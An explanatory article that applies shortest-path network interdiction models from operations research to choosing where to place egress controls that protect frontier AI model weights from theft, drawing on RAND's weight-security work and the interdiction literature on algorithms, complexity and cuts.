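# Shortest-path network interdiction as a model for placing egress controls around frontier AI model weights

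## What is being guarded, and what is a network interdiction model?

Shortest-path network interdiction is a problem in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning under limited resources. One party wants to cross a network by the shortest route. The other has a limited budget for blocking or slowing connections, and spends it to make the shortest remaining route as long as possible. Researchers first used models of this kind to study military supply lines, and have since applied them to smuggling, border crossings and computer intrusion.

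The same picture fits the newer problem of preventing theft of the files that make up an advanced AI model. A thief who has reached those files still has to get them out. There are finitely many ways out, but no company can guard all of them equally well. Does guarding a few connections well protect the files against a thief who can see which ones are guarded and take another route?

### Model weights and the value of a copy

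An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

The research organisation RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why using a stolen copy of a model is so much cheaper than training one. Producing weights takes training data, algorithmic knowledge and a lot of computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen copy takes only the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. Newer models have long overtaken the ones these figures describe,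 but the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running a model is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter.

The theft of model weights is a safety concern as well as a financial one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would carry much the same risks as openly published weights, potentially without any of the mitigations. Thieves would also not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to deploy models with some care.

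According to the same account, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and a non-exhaustive search of 2026 news found none since. This is only slightly reassuring, because RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

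Weights are not the only thing worth stealing from an AI company, but they suit a network model unusually well. An architecture is small enough to leave in an engineer's head. The research techniques behind a model are harder still to pin down: Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that such knowledge generally has no single digital form, and that some of it can pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights, by contrast, are a large file in a known place, and most ways of stealing them involve moving that file somewhere else. (Not all do. Some of the 38 attack vectors on RAND's list never send the file across a network.)

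### Egress, and two facts about weights

Egress is data leaving a protected computing environment. Most of it is legitimate, such as the answers a chatbot sends to customers. An egress control is any measure that blocks, slows, inspects or records egress. RAND's recommendations include logs of sensitive interactions, automated detection of anomalies, hardware that limits the rate of output and, as the strictest measure, storage with no outside connection. An egress bandwidth limit caps how much data may leave per unit of time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted one.

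RAND based its analysis on two technical assumptions about frontier models. The first is that the weights fill terabytes, which RAND expected to grow substantially, so an unauthorised copy is slow to transfer out and easier to notice or prevent. The second is that a commercial model must stay reachable online, usually through an interface that customers' software can call, so its owner cannot protect the weights by disconnecting the machines that hold them.

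RAND's experts disagreed about whether to limit the rate of outgoing data. Some considered rate limits extremely useful and thought they would hardly disturb legitimate use. Others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

The second assumption may also be weaker than it was in 2024, at least for some models. In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more and more of a model's value from internal use and less from selling access. It could therefore keep the model on a network with no external connections, and keep the weights in more isolated enclaves inside that network, with a bandwidth limit at each enclave's edge. This isn't possible for a model whose value comes from serving the public.

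How much protection is enough depends on who might come. RAND grades it on a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year.
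- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

In 2024, RAND judged that no one could reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

### A road network with three routes

Suppose a smuggler can drive from a town to a port by three routes. The highway takes three hours and the old road takes four. Both leave town along the same street and cross the same bridge before they split. The mountain road avoids the bridge and takes seven hours.

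In the model, the town, the port and the junctions between them are nodes. A one-way connection between two nodes is an arc, so an ordinary two-way road counts as two arcs. The town is the source, written *s*, and the port is the sink, written *t*. Each arc has a length, which here is driving time but can be anything that adds up along a route, such as money or effort. The shortest path is the route from source to sink with the smallest total length, which at the start is the highway.

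The police want to delay the smuggler, and they have the budget for either one road closure or one checkpoint that slows traffic. Either measure is an interdiction because it removes an arc or lengthens it. The table gives the smuggler's driving time, in hours, under each choice.

| What the police do | Highway | Old road | Mountain road | Fastest trip left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
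| Close the mountain road | 3 | 4 | closed | 3 |
| Close the highway beyond the bridge | closed | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Put a 2-hour checkpoint on the bridge | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Put a 10-hour checkpoint on the bridge | 13 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Close the bridge | closed | closed | 7 | 7 |

Closing the highway, which the smuggler was about to use, delays him by only an hour because the old road is nearly as good. The police should spend the money on the bridge instead, because it is a chokepoint that every fast route must cross. A checkpoint there that adds ten hours delays the smuggler no more than one that adds four, because by then the mountain road is the fastest way to the port. To delay him further, the police would have to spend money on the mountain road, which was too slow to be worth using when they made their plan. With money for two closures, they could close both the bridge and the mountain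 road. These two arcs form a cut, meaning a set of arcs whose removal leaves no route at all.

The police move first, and the smuggler sees what they have done before choosing a road. Economists call this a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game. Because the smuggler can change routes, the police have to work out the smuggler's best reply to each plan, not just how much the plan disrupts the present route. They then pick the plan whose best reply is worst for the smuggler. Mathematicians call a problem with this nested structure bilevel. The model cautiously assumes that the smuggler knows the network and can see the defences.

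For weights, the source would be a machine that holds them and the sink a machine outside that the thief controls. The arcs would be the connections, or the steps of an intrusion, between them. Their lengths are much harder to estimate than driving times, partly because they depend on the attacker. RAND notes that a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays far less for another attack than it would if it started from scratch. The same path can therefore be much longer for the amateurs of SL1 than for the agencies of SL5.

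The best defence against one attacker may not be the best against another. Busam, Schäfer and Ruzika (2020), in *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem*, studied a version in which two travellers assign different lengths to the same arcs and the interdictor wants to hinder both. They built networks in which the number of distinct best compromises, where hindering one traveller more means hindering the other less, grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

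### Who is the attacker?

The original papers often use the names "attacker" and "defender" the other way round. The word "interdiction" comes from warfare, where the side that cuts a road is the attacker. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, accordingly define interdiction as an attack on an arc. In *Decomposition Based Refinement for the Network Interdiction Problem* (2023), the "defender" travels the shortest path and the "attacker" destroys arcs.

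Computer security uses the opposite convention. In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), the attacker is an intruder trying to reach critical assets and the defender tries to stop them. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) avoids the clash with a third convention, in which an "interdictor" places patrols or sensors and an "evader" tries to slip past them. From here on, the defender interdicts and the attacker travels through the network, whatever terms the cited paper uses.

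### From supply lines to shortest paths

The study of network interdiction began with railways. In the 1950s, analysts at RAND, which later wrote about model weights, estimated how much military material the Soviet Union could move into Europe by train. Within a decade, a colleague there was asking which single link's failure would most reduce a rail network's capacity.

During the Vietnam War years, researchers added a limit on the attacker's resources to the question. McMasters and Mustin (1970), in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*, considered a planner who must decide which targets to hit, and how hard, to reduce the capacity of an enemy's supply network. Ghare, Montgomery and Turner (1971), in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network*, considered a field commander with similar limits who faces an enemy on several battlefields and looks for the set of arcs whose removal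 leaves the smallest flow of war material per unit of time.

Both papers measure how much gets through, while shortest-path interdiction measures the length of a single route. The difference matters for weights because a thief needs a route with enough capacity to carry terabytes. A shortest-path model can account for file size only indirectly, for instance by treating a slow connection as a long arc.

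Interdiction models shifted from volume to path length in the late 1970s. Fulkerson and Harding (1977), in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*, let the defender lengthen arcs at a fixed price per unit and asked how long the shortest path could become within a budget. Golden (1978), in *A problem in network interdiction*, instead looked for the cheapest way to raise the shortest path to a target length. Both versions are continuous, meaning the defender can lengthen arcs by arbitrarily small amounts. Both reduce to minimum-cost flow, the textbook problem of shipping goods through a network as cheaply as possible, which computers solve quickly.

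All-or-nothing choices are much harder. In *Finding the most vital arcs in a network*, Ball, Golden and Vohra (1989) asked which arcs to remove to lengthen the shortest path most, when removing each arc uses a set amount of a fixed budget. They proved the problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also found a related problem that a computer can solve efficiently and that gives a lower bound on the best result.

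In the same year, *The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem* (Malik, Mittal and Gupta, 1989) considered the simpler case in which the defender may remove any *k* arcs. For *k* = 1, it gave an algorithm that takes about as long as finding a shortest path. *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes*, by Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber, later corrected some errors in that paper. It also proved that the problem for general *k* is NP-hard even when every arc has the same length, so the difficulty comes from choosing which arcs to remove together.

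Israeli and Wood combined these strands in 2002. In their model, an interdictor with a limited budget can destroy arcs or lengthen them. They rewrote the two-sided contest as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They also devised algorithms that were orders of magnitude faster than solving that program directly. Busam and colleagues rank the paper among the most prominent on the general problem.

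### Interdiction and stolen data so far

Nobody appears to have published an application of this model to weights leaving an AI company. Three differently worded searches of arXiv, the preprint server where much AI research first appears, found none. The searches did not cover the wider web, and they would not have found unpublished work inside companies or governments.

The closest match is *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), in which attackers try to move data from a source to a sink across a small network. The earlier work it reviews includes a leader-follower game about where to look for botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that may send stolen data out along one or several paths, and models of attackers who differ in what they know about the system. None of this work is about AI weights. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*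 draws on path interdiction and budgeted defence to protect Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation.

People who write about securing weights have used other methods. RAND based its benchmarks on published guidance and interviews with about thirty experts, while Thiergart and colleagues held workshops with security staff from AI companies, data centres and government. RAND still reached a conclusion similar to that of the mountain road example, without any optimisation. It warned that different kinds of attack can act as independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending against one kind does not make up for a gap in the defence against another.

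## How does the model choose which connections to guard?

The police in the road example had so few options that they could try them all, but this is impractical on a larger network. If a network has 400 arcs and the defender can interdict 30 of them, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible plans, and each would need its own shortest-path calculation. Israeli and Wood's model finds the best plan without checking every one.

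### The formula

The whole contest fits on one line, in which *k* runs over the arcs of the network:

> maximise over *x* the minimum over *y* of Σₖ (cₖ + dₖxₖ) yₖ

| Symbol | Meaning | In the road example |
|---|---|---|
| cₖ | Length of arc *k* before any interdiction | Driving time on a stretch of road |
| dₖ | Length that interdiction adds to arc *k* | Delay at a checkpoint |
| xₖ | 1 if the defender interdicts arc *k*, otherwise 0 | Whether the police put a checkpoint there |
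| yₖ | 1 if the attacker uses arc *k*, otherwise 0 | Whether the smuggler drives along it |
| rₖ | Cost of interdicting arc *k* | Officers the checkpoint needs |
| r₀ | The defender's budget | Officers available |

The sum is the total length of the arcs the attacker uses, including any delays on them. The inner minimum is therefore the length of the attacker's shortest route once the defender has committed to plan *x*. The defender chooses the plan that maximizes this length, which gives the outer maximum.

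Each side also has a constraint. The defender must stay within budget, so Σₖ rₖxₖ ≤ r₀, often shortened in the literature to r·x ≤ r₀. The attacker's arcs must form a route from source to sink, which the model ensures with one flow-balance equation per node. The number of arcs the attacker uses out of a node, minus the number used into it, must be 1 at the source, −1 at the sink and 0 everywhere else, so an attacker who enters an intermediate node must also leave it.

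A defender may want to guard a machine rather than a connection. The usual method is to split the machine's node into an entrance and an exit joined by a single arc, so that guarding the machine means interdicting that arc. *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* (Lee, 2016) also uses this method.

The model represents each control by only two numbers, its cost rₖ and the length dₖ it adds. A control that records traffic without slowing it has no effect in the formula unless someone decides how much length to add for the attacker's traffic being recorded.

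### Turning two decisions into one

Ordinary optimisation software cannot handle a minimum inside a maximum. Israeli and Wood get rid of the inner minimum in four steps.

1. **Fix the defender's plan.** Every arc now has a known length, and the attacker faces an ordinary shortest-path problem. This is a linear program, in which every expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Nothing in it explicitly forces yₖ to be 0 or 1. It does not have to, because, as Viens, Hart and Ferris (2025), in *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition*, point out, the flow-balance equations have a structure that yields whole numbers anyway.

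2. **Write down the dual.** A linear program that minimises something has a twin, its dual, that maximises something else and reaches the same best value. The dual of the attacker's problem has one unknown πᵢ for each node *i* and one constraint for each arc. If arc *k* runs from node *i* to node *j*, its constraint is πⱼ − πᵢ ≤ cₖ + dₖxₖ. The aim is to make πₜ, the value at the sink, as large as possible while πₛ, the value at the source, stays at 0.

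3. **Check that the two problems agree.** Think of πᵢ as a label on node *i*. The label may rise along an arc by no more than the arc's length, so the label at the sink cannot exceed the length of any route, including the shortest. Labelling every node with its true distance from the source satisfies all the constraints and brings πₜ up to exactly the length of the shortest route.

4. **Release the plan.** The attacker's problem is now a maximisation, as the defender's was from the start. One program can therefore choose *x* and π together.

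The result is a single mixed-integer program:

> maximise πₜ
>
> subject to πⱼ − πᵢ − dₖxₖ ≤ cₖ for every arc *k* from *i* to *j*,
>
> πₛ = 0, Σₖ rₖxₖ ≤ r₀, and every xₖ equal to 0 or 1

In this program, πᵢ is the attacker's distance from the source to node *i* after interdiction, although a solver may return a smaller value for a node off the attacker's best route because the objective includes only πₜ. The values show a defender how far the plan keeps an attacker from every node in the network, including the sink.

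The original formula multiplied two unknowns, xₖ and yₖ. The new one multiplies xₖ only by the known number dₖ, so standard software can solve it. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, notes that the same reduction works whenever arc lengths are linear in the defender's yes-or-no choices. It therefore applies to two controls on one arc if their delays add up, but not directly if the second control is useful only when the first is in place.

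The program is also compact. *Network Interdiction Goes Neural* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the program for a network with 12 arcs, of which the defender may interdict one. This program has 13 constraints, one for each arc and one for the budget.

### Delaying an arc and destroying it

The same formula covers both delays and closures. A delay adds a finite length dₖ, which the attacker may accept. The defender represents a closure by setting dₖ so high that no attacker would choose the arc.

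Suppose the attacker has routes of length 2, 12 and 20, and the defender can destroy two arcs. Destroying two arcs on the shortest route wastes the second, because losing one arc already makes the route unusable, and the attacker switches to the route of length 12. Destroying one arc on each of the two shortest routes forces the attacker onto the route of length 20, which is the best the defender can do.

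Now suppose that the routes share no arcs, and that the defender represents destroying an arc by adding an artificial delay of 6 to it. Two delays on the shortest route bring its length to 14, so the attacker appears to take the route of length 12. One delay on each of the two shortest routes brings their lengths to 8 and 18, so the attacker appears to take the first. The program therefore puts both delays on the shortest route, which gives the defender 8 units less real delay than the best plan.

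| Artificial delay | Apparent result, both arcs on the shortest route | Apparent result, one arc on each of the two shortest | Plan the program picks | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 8 | Both on the shortest | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 16 | One on each | 20 |
| 18 or more | 12 | 20 | One on each | 20 |

With any delay below 10, the program picks the wrong plan. Between 10 and 18, it picks the right plan but understates how well that plan works.

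A very large artificial delay is safe, but it makes the program harder to solve. A solver usually begins by letting xₖ take fractional values instead of only 0 or 1. This gives an optimistic estimate of the best result, which the solver then tightens by splitting the problem into cases. If destroying an arc adds 1,000 to its length, closing less than 2% of the arc is enough to turn a route of length 2 into one of length 20. If the defender may attack arcs on all three routes in the example, allowing fractions gives an estimate of 678 when the artificial delay is 1,000, and about 23 when it is 18. The true answer is 20 in both cases, but the solver has much more work to do when it starts from 678.

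### The defender proposes and the attacker replies

Israeli and Wood also devised two algorithms that avoid giving the whole program to a solver at once. Both alternate between two steps. A master problem chooses a plan for the defender, then a shortest-path routine finds the attacker's best route against that plan. Each route adds a constraint on all later plans.

The first algorithm is a version of Benders decomposition, a general technique that splits a large problem into two smaller ones and passes information between them. Viens and colleagues run it on a small example network. The direct route goes from *s* to *c* to *d* to *t*. An attacker can avoid the first arc by going through *a* or *b*, and the last arc by going through *e* or *f*, but cannot avoid the arc from *c* to *d*. Every arc has length 1, and interdicting an arc adds 3 to its length.

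The table shows one possible exchange when the defender may interdict one arc. The third column gives the length the defender hopes for, based only on the routes that have come up so far.

| Round | Proposed arc | Hoped-for length | Attacker's reply | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No limit | *s*→*c*→*d*→*t* | 3 |
| 2 | *s*→*c* | 6 | *s*→*a*→*c*→*d*→*t* | 4 |
| 3 | *d*→*t* | 6 | *s*→*c*→*d*→*e*→*t* | 4 |
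| 4 | *c*→*d* | 6 | *s*→*c*→*d*→*t* | 6 |

After the first round the defender knows one route. Let *z* be the length of the shortest route, which the defender wants to maximize. The known route gives the constraint z ≤ 3 + 3(x_sc + x_cd + x_dt), because it has length 3 and each of its arcs that the defender interdicts adds 3. The second reply adds z ≤ 4 + 3(x_sa + x_ac + x_cd + x_dt), and each later reply adds a constraint in the same way. The largest *z* that the constraints allow is an upper bound on what any plan can achieve. A new constraint can lower this bound but never raise it, while each reply gives the length that an actual plan achieves. When the bound equals an achieved length, as in round 4, no other plan can do better and the algorithm stops.

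This network has nine routes, but the exchange above needed only three of them, and the run that Viens and colleagues report needed only two. The algorithm adds a route only when it is the attacker's best response to some proposal. This matters because a large network can have more routes than any computer could list, most of them too long to interest the attacker.

Viens and colleagues then ask whether the defender has other plans that are just as good. This is useful when the lengths are only estimates, or when the defender has reasons to prefer one plan that the formula does not include. The final constraints of the master problem give a list of candidates, but the list can be too generous. With two interdictions, the constraints allowed three plans with an apparent length of 7:

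- *s*→*c* and *c*→*d*, which really gives 7;
- *c*→*d* and *d*→*t*, which also gives 7;
- *s*→*c* and *d*→*t*, which gives only 5, because the attacker can go around both arcs.

So the defender must run one more shortest-path calculation on each candidate before trusting it. With three interdictions, the only best plan interdicts all three arcs of the direct route and raises the length of the attacker's best route to 8. The first interdiction adds 3 to that length, and the second and third add only 1 each.

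The second algorithm suits the case in which interdiction destroys arcs, and it needs no artificial delays. Its master problem is a covering problem in which the defender chooses a set of arcs, within budget, that includes at least one arc from every route on a list. The list starts empty. Each time the defender proposes a set, the attacker finds the shortest surviving route, and the algorithm adds it to the list. The algorithm also keeps the best plan found so far. Any better plan must break every route on the list, since none of those routes is longer than the shortest route that survives the best plan. Once no set within budget can break them all, the stored plan is optimal.

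In the example with routes of length 2, 12 and 20, the attacker first chooses the route of length 2. The defender breaks it, and the attacker chooses the route of length 12. The defender then breaks both, and the attacker chooses the route of length 20. Breaking all three routes would take three arcs, but the defender can break only two, so the procedure stops with an answer of 20.

The same reasoning speeds up the Benders method. Israeli and Wood add constraints called supervalid inequalities, which may exclude some of the best plans but can exclude all of them only if the algorithm has already found one. One such constraint requires each new plan to guard at least one connection on every route that is no longer than the current best result. They report that these inequalities also help when the solver works directly on the original mixed-integer program.

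### How long the computation takes

Israeli and Wood's decomposition algorithms were orders of magnitude faster than solving the mixed-integer program directly, but later papers disagree about how large a network they solved. *Decomposition Based Refinement for the Network Interdiction Problem* gives the largest as 240 nodes and 1,042 arcs. *Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs* (2013) reports that the Benders method efficiently solved networks of up to a few thousand nodes.

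The difficulty of the problem depends on the defender's budget as well as the size of the network. With 400 arcs, there are 400 plans to compare for a budget of one and 79,800 for a budget of two, and the number grows very quickly after that. If the budget is large enough to destroy a whole cut, the defender has nothing left to calculate, because no route remains. The problem is hard for budgets in between, where the defender can do real damage but cannot close the network.

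The shape of the network also affects how hard the problem is to solve. Yeh solved the mixed-integer program on 36 grids with CBC, a free solver. On all 18 grids with three or five rows, CBC found the best value for the attacker's route length and proved it optimal, in 17 cases within ten seconds. On the 18 larger grids, which went up to 15 by 30, it found good plans but could not prove any of them optimal in the time allowed. A narrow grid has few arcs side by side, so an attacker has few ways around a blockage.

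Computing time should therefore not be an obstacle to using the model on a network with a few hundred arcs. However, the answer is only as good as the lengths and costs entered into the model, and the proof of optimality does not show that those inputs are correct.

### Why no method is fast on every network

The choice is difficult largely because the value of destroying an arc depends on which others are destroyed. Yeh gives an example with two separate routes of length 2 and a third of length 3. Destroying any single arc achieves nothing, because at least one route of length 2 survives, so a planner who rated arcs one at a time would conclude that all of them were worthless. Destroying one arc on each of the short routes, however, raises the length of the attacker's shortest route to 3.

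Complexity theory classifies the problem's difficulty using a yes-or-no version: can the defender, within budget, make every route at least as long as some target? A plan that does so can be checked with a single shortest-path calculation, which places the problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. According to *Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs*, shortest-path interdiction on a network of one-way arcs is strongly NP-complete, meaning that it stays hard even when all the lengths and costs are small numbers.

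Even a plan that is nearly the best is hard to guarantee. Khachiyan, Boros, Borys and colleagues (2008) showed in *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems* that when the defender may remove a fixed number of arcs, it is NP-hard to approximate the greatest possible shortest-path length within any factor below 2. Suppose the best plan would delay the attacker by 20 hours. A fast method that always found a plan worth more than half of the best, here more than 10 hours, could also be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

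Khachiyan and colleagues found that the problem becomes easy if the defender has a separate allowance at each node instead of one budget for the whole network. A small extension of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, solves this version by working backwards from the sink. If the defender can remove two of the arcs leaving a node, it removes the two that offer the shortest onward routes, and the attacker has to take the third-best. That settles the attacker's distance from the node, and the calculation moves to the next one. The problem is therefore easy for a security team that gives every site a fixed number of closures. If the team could move money between sites, it would do at least as well with the same total, but it would have to solve the hard problem.

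Lee later strengthened the negative result, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain constraint puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best, whether 2 or 1,000, even if it is allowed to exceed the budget by a constant factor. On one-way networks without loops, the factor by which a fast method may fall short grows with the square root of the best achievable length. If the best plan would force the attacker to take 10,000 steps, a fast method could guarantee at most on the order of 100.

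Lee also covers the reverse problem, in which the defender removes as few arcs as possible so that no route shorter than a target length remains. This problem does have fast approximation methods, but their guarantees get worse as the network grows.

These results apply to worst-case networks, so a particular company's network may not be hard to solve. Yeh's small grids show how quickly a solver can finish when the structure is favourable. But a vendor who promises a fast, near-optimal plan for any network probably cannot deliver it.

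The problem becomes much easier to solve if each route is judged by its worst arc rather than by the sum of its arcs. *Solving Min-Max Problems with Applications to Games* (Andersson, 2008) studies a defender who wants to reduce the width of the attacker's best route, meaning the capacity of its narrowest arc. The defender can pick a capacity, ignore all arcs that carry no more than that, and check whether the budget is enough to separate source from sink in what remains. This is a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly, and repeating it with different capacities soon finds the smallest width that the defender can force. For a thief with terabytes to move, width determines how fast a single route can carry the file, though it does not count the effort of reaching that route.

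### What solvers have changed since 2024

The newest exact work has mostly shown that older methods were better than their reputation. Many researchers use metaheuristics for interdiction, which search for good plans by trial and improvement but don't prove how good the result is. Yeh co-wrote a 2025 paper of this kind, which stated that exact methods fall short on large problems. Its model went beyond shortest-path interdiction because the defender also had to keep the guarded nodes supplied.

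Yeh's 2026 paper checks the earlier results against the dual formulation. On the grids where the solver could prove the optimum, the metaheuristic's published averages were 3.55% below it, and the gap widened as the grids grew. A new method built around the mixed-integer program beat the best of thirty published runs on 13 of the 18 smaller grids and on all 18 larger ones. The original claim was partly right, because exact methods stop proving optimality on the larger grids. But without the exact values, nobody could have known that the metaheuristic fell short of the optimum.

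The same paper identifies a problem that arises when several routes tie for shortest. In the older model, the defender's supply routes had to avoid the attacker's route. The software chose arbitrarily among tied routes, and the defender's costs depended on its choice. In a small constructed example, the supply cost was 7 in half of sixty trials and 9 in the other half, even though the network and the defender's plan stayed the same. Yeh therefore treats every arc on any shortest route as one the attacker may use. A defender who stations extra guards along the attacker's predicted route would need to do the same.

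General-purpose software has improved too. MibS, which solves many kinds of bilevel problems, includes a Benders constraint made specifically for interdiction. *Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) compares the solver's constraints and its rules for splitting a problem into cases. It notes interdiction as an exception to its general findings on splitting, because the two sides' decisions are so closely linked.

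*Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (Zhou, Jiang and Shen, 2026) looks for structure that a solver can exploit. The example with routes of length 2, 12 and 20 contains both patterns in the title. Destroying an arc on the route of length 12 gains nothing by itself, but it gains 8 once the shortest route is gone. This is the supermodular pattern, in which each interdiction makes the other more valuable. Two arcs on the same route follow the submodular pattern, because destroying the second adds nothing after the first. If all the arcs that the defender may interdict follow one of the two patterns, a solver can add much stronger constraints and discard bad plans sooner.

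Zhou and colleagues work out when this happens. In general, it depends only on where the interdictable arcs are, not on their lengths. Their method was at least about ten times as fast as the alternatives. In one experiment, the solver MibS ran out of time on networks with 5,000 arcs, while the new method solved networks with 10,000 arcs in under 250 seconds. The tests used problems about the cost and volume of flow. The theory also covers shortest-path interdiction, but the speed-up there has not been measured.

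When a network is too large for any exact method, the defender can divide it into pieces, as in *Decomposition Based Refinement for the Network Interdiction Problem*. The paper's method allocates the budget one unit at a time. At each step it solves small problems around the nodes on the attacker's current best route, since interdicting arcs elsewhere would not lengthen that route. It then tries dropping arcs it has already chosen and keeps any change that helps. On large grids, its plans came close to the quality of an exact solver's and took less time to find. The method does not guarantee the quality of its plan, but it can work on many pieces at once.

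Machine learning has had a more mixed record. The same paper reports that an earlier attempt with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, produced plans significantly worse than the best one and did not scale well. Zhang and colleagues instead used a graph neural network, a model that learns from data in the form of nodes and links. Such networks do well on problems that a computer can solve by building up from answers to smaller versions. Interdiction is not one of these problems, so Zhang and colleagues first convert the contest into the single mixed-integer program. They then represent that program as a graph, with nodes for the defender's choices, the distance labels and the constraints, and train the network on it to predict which arcs to interdict. They report that the network outperformed their baseline models on two tasks and had advantages over exact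 solvers.

The defender can easily check a neural network's plan, because one shortest-path calculation gives the path length it forces on the attacker. The defender still needs the upper bound from an exact solver to find out how much better another plan might be.

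## When is the best defence at a chokepoint?

The police in the road example could stop the smuggler completely by closing the bridge and the mountain road, because those two arcs form a cut. A defender who can afford a whole cut should look for the cheapest one, which a computer can find quickly. With less money, the best plan may be unrelated to any cut, and it depends on whether the attacker wants to get out cheaply, quickly or unseen.

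### When the defender can afford a whole cut

Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, define a cut by dividing the nodes into two groups, one containing the source and the other the sink. The cut consists of the arcs from the source's group to the sink's group. Every route from source to sink uses at least one of these arcs, so removing them all leaves no route.

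If each arc has a number, the minimum cut is the cut whose arcs have the smallest total. When the numbers are capacities, that total equals the largest flow the network can carry. Ford and Fulkerson stated this result, the max-flow min-cut theorem, in a 1954 RAND report. *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* reproduces a 1955 map of the railways between the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which shows a maximum flow of 163,000 tons and a cut of exactly that capacity, labelled "The bottleneck". According to *Unit Perturbations in Budgeted Spanning Tree Problems* (2022), Ford and Fulkerson began studying minimum cuts to find out how far an enemy with a limited budget could reduce a network's capacity.

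A defender who wants to disconnect the network should choose the cut with the lowest total cost, which may not be the one with the fewest arcs. If closing a main gateway costs 10 and closing each of the three connections that feed it costs 2, the defender should close the three connections, for a total of 6.

*A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges* (Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues, 2018) studies arc removal only for budgets too small to remove every arc in a cut, because a minimum-cut calculation settles the case of larger budgets.

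The easy case requires controls that can close a connection completely and a defender willing to use them on every arc of a cut. Controls that only delay the attacker still leave a route open, though a slower one, however large the defender's budget. A company that sells access to its model will not close a whole cut, because at least one arc in any cut carries the model's answers to customers.

### When the budget is too small

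A defender who lacks the resources to remove a whole cut can sometimes do best by removing arcs that do not all belong to the same cut. Israeli and Wood showed this with a small network in which every arc has length 1, the defender can remove two arcs, and the best two do not belong to any one cut.

A network with ten arcs, all of length 1, has the same property. The attacker travels from *s* to a halfway node *m*, and from there to *t*. Each half of the journey offers one direct arc and two detours:

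- from *s* to *m*: *s*→*m*, *s*→*a*→*m* or *s*→*b*→*m*;
- from *m* to *t*: *m*→*t*, *m*→*c*→*t* or *m*→*d*→*t*.

The shortest route is *s*→*m*→*t*, with length 2. Disconnecting the network takes three removals in the same half, but the defender can make only two. If the defender removes two arcs in the first half, the attacker takes the remaining detour and then the direct arc to *t*, a route of length 3. If the defender removes both direct arcs, the attacker needs a detour in each half, and the route has length 4. No cut contains both direct arcs, because *s*→*m* is in a cut only if *m* is on the sink's side, and *m*→*t* is in a cut only if *m* is on the source's side.

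*The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem* gave an exact algorithm for choosing *k* arcs to remove, based on the assumption that the best *k* arcs always lie in one cut. On the ten-arc counterexample, a search confined to cuts would stop at a length of 3 and return it as the best possible. The assumption fails because lengths add up along a route, so a defender can gain by obstructing the same route twice, but a minimal cut never includes two arcs one behind the other. *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes* corrected the error in 1995, before Israeli and Wood's paper.

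The node *m* is an obvious chokepoint, and a defender who could close it would do so. The example assumes that the defender can act only on arcs, as might be the case if legitimate traffic had to pass through *m*. Yeh uses a similar layout to make the opposite point. Two first steps lead to a middle node and two second steps lead away from it. This gives four shortest routes, and a delay at the middle node lengthens all of them. If the defender has an effective control for such a node, the chokepoint is the right place for it.

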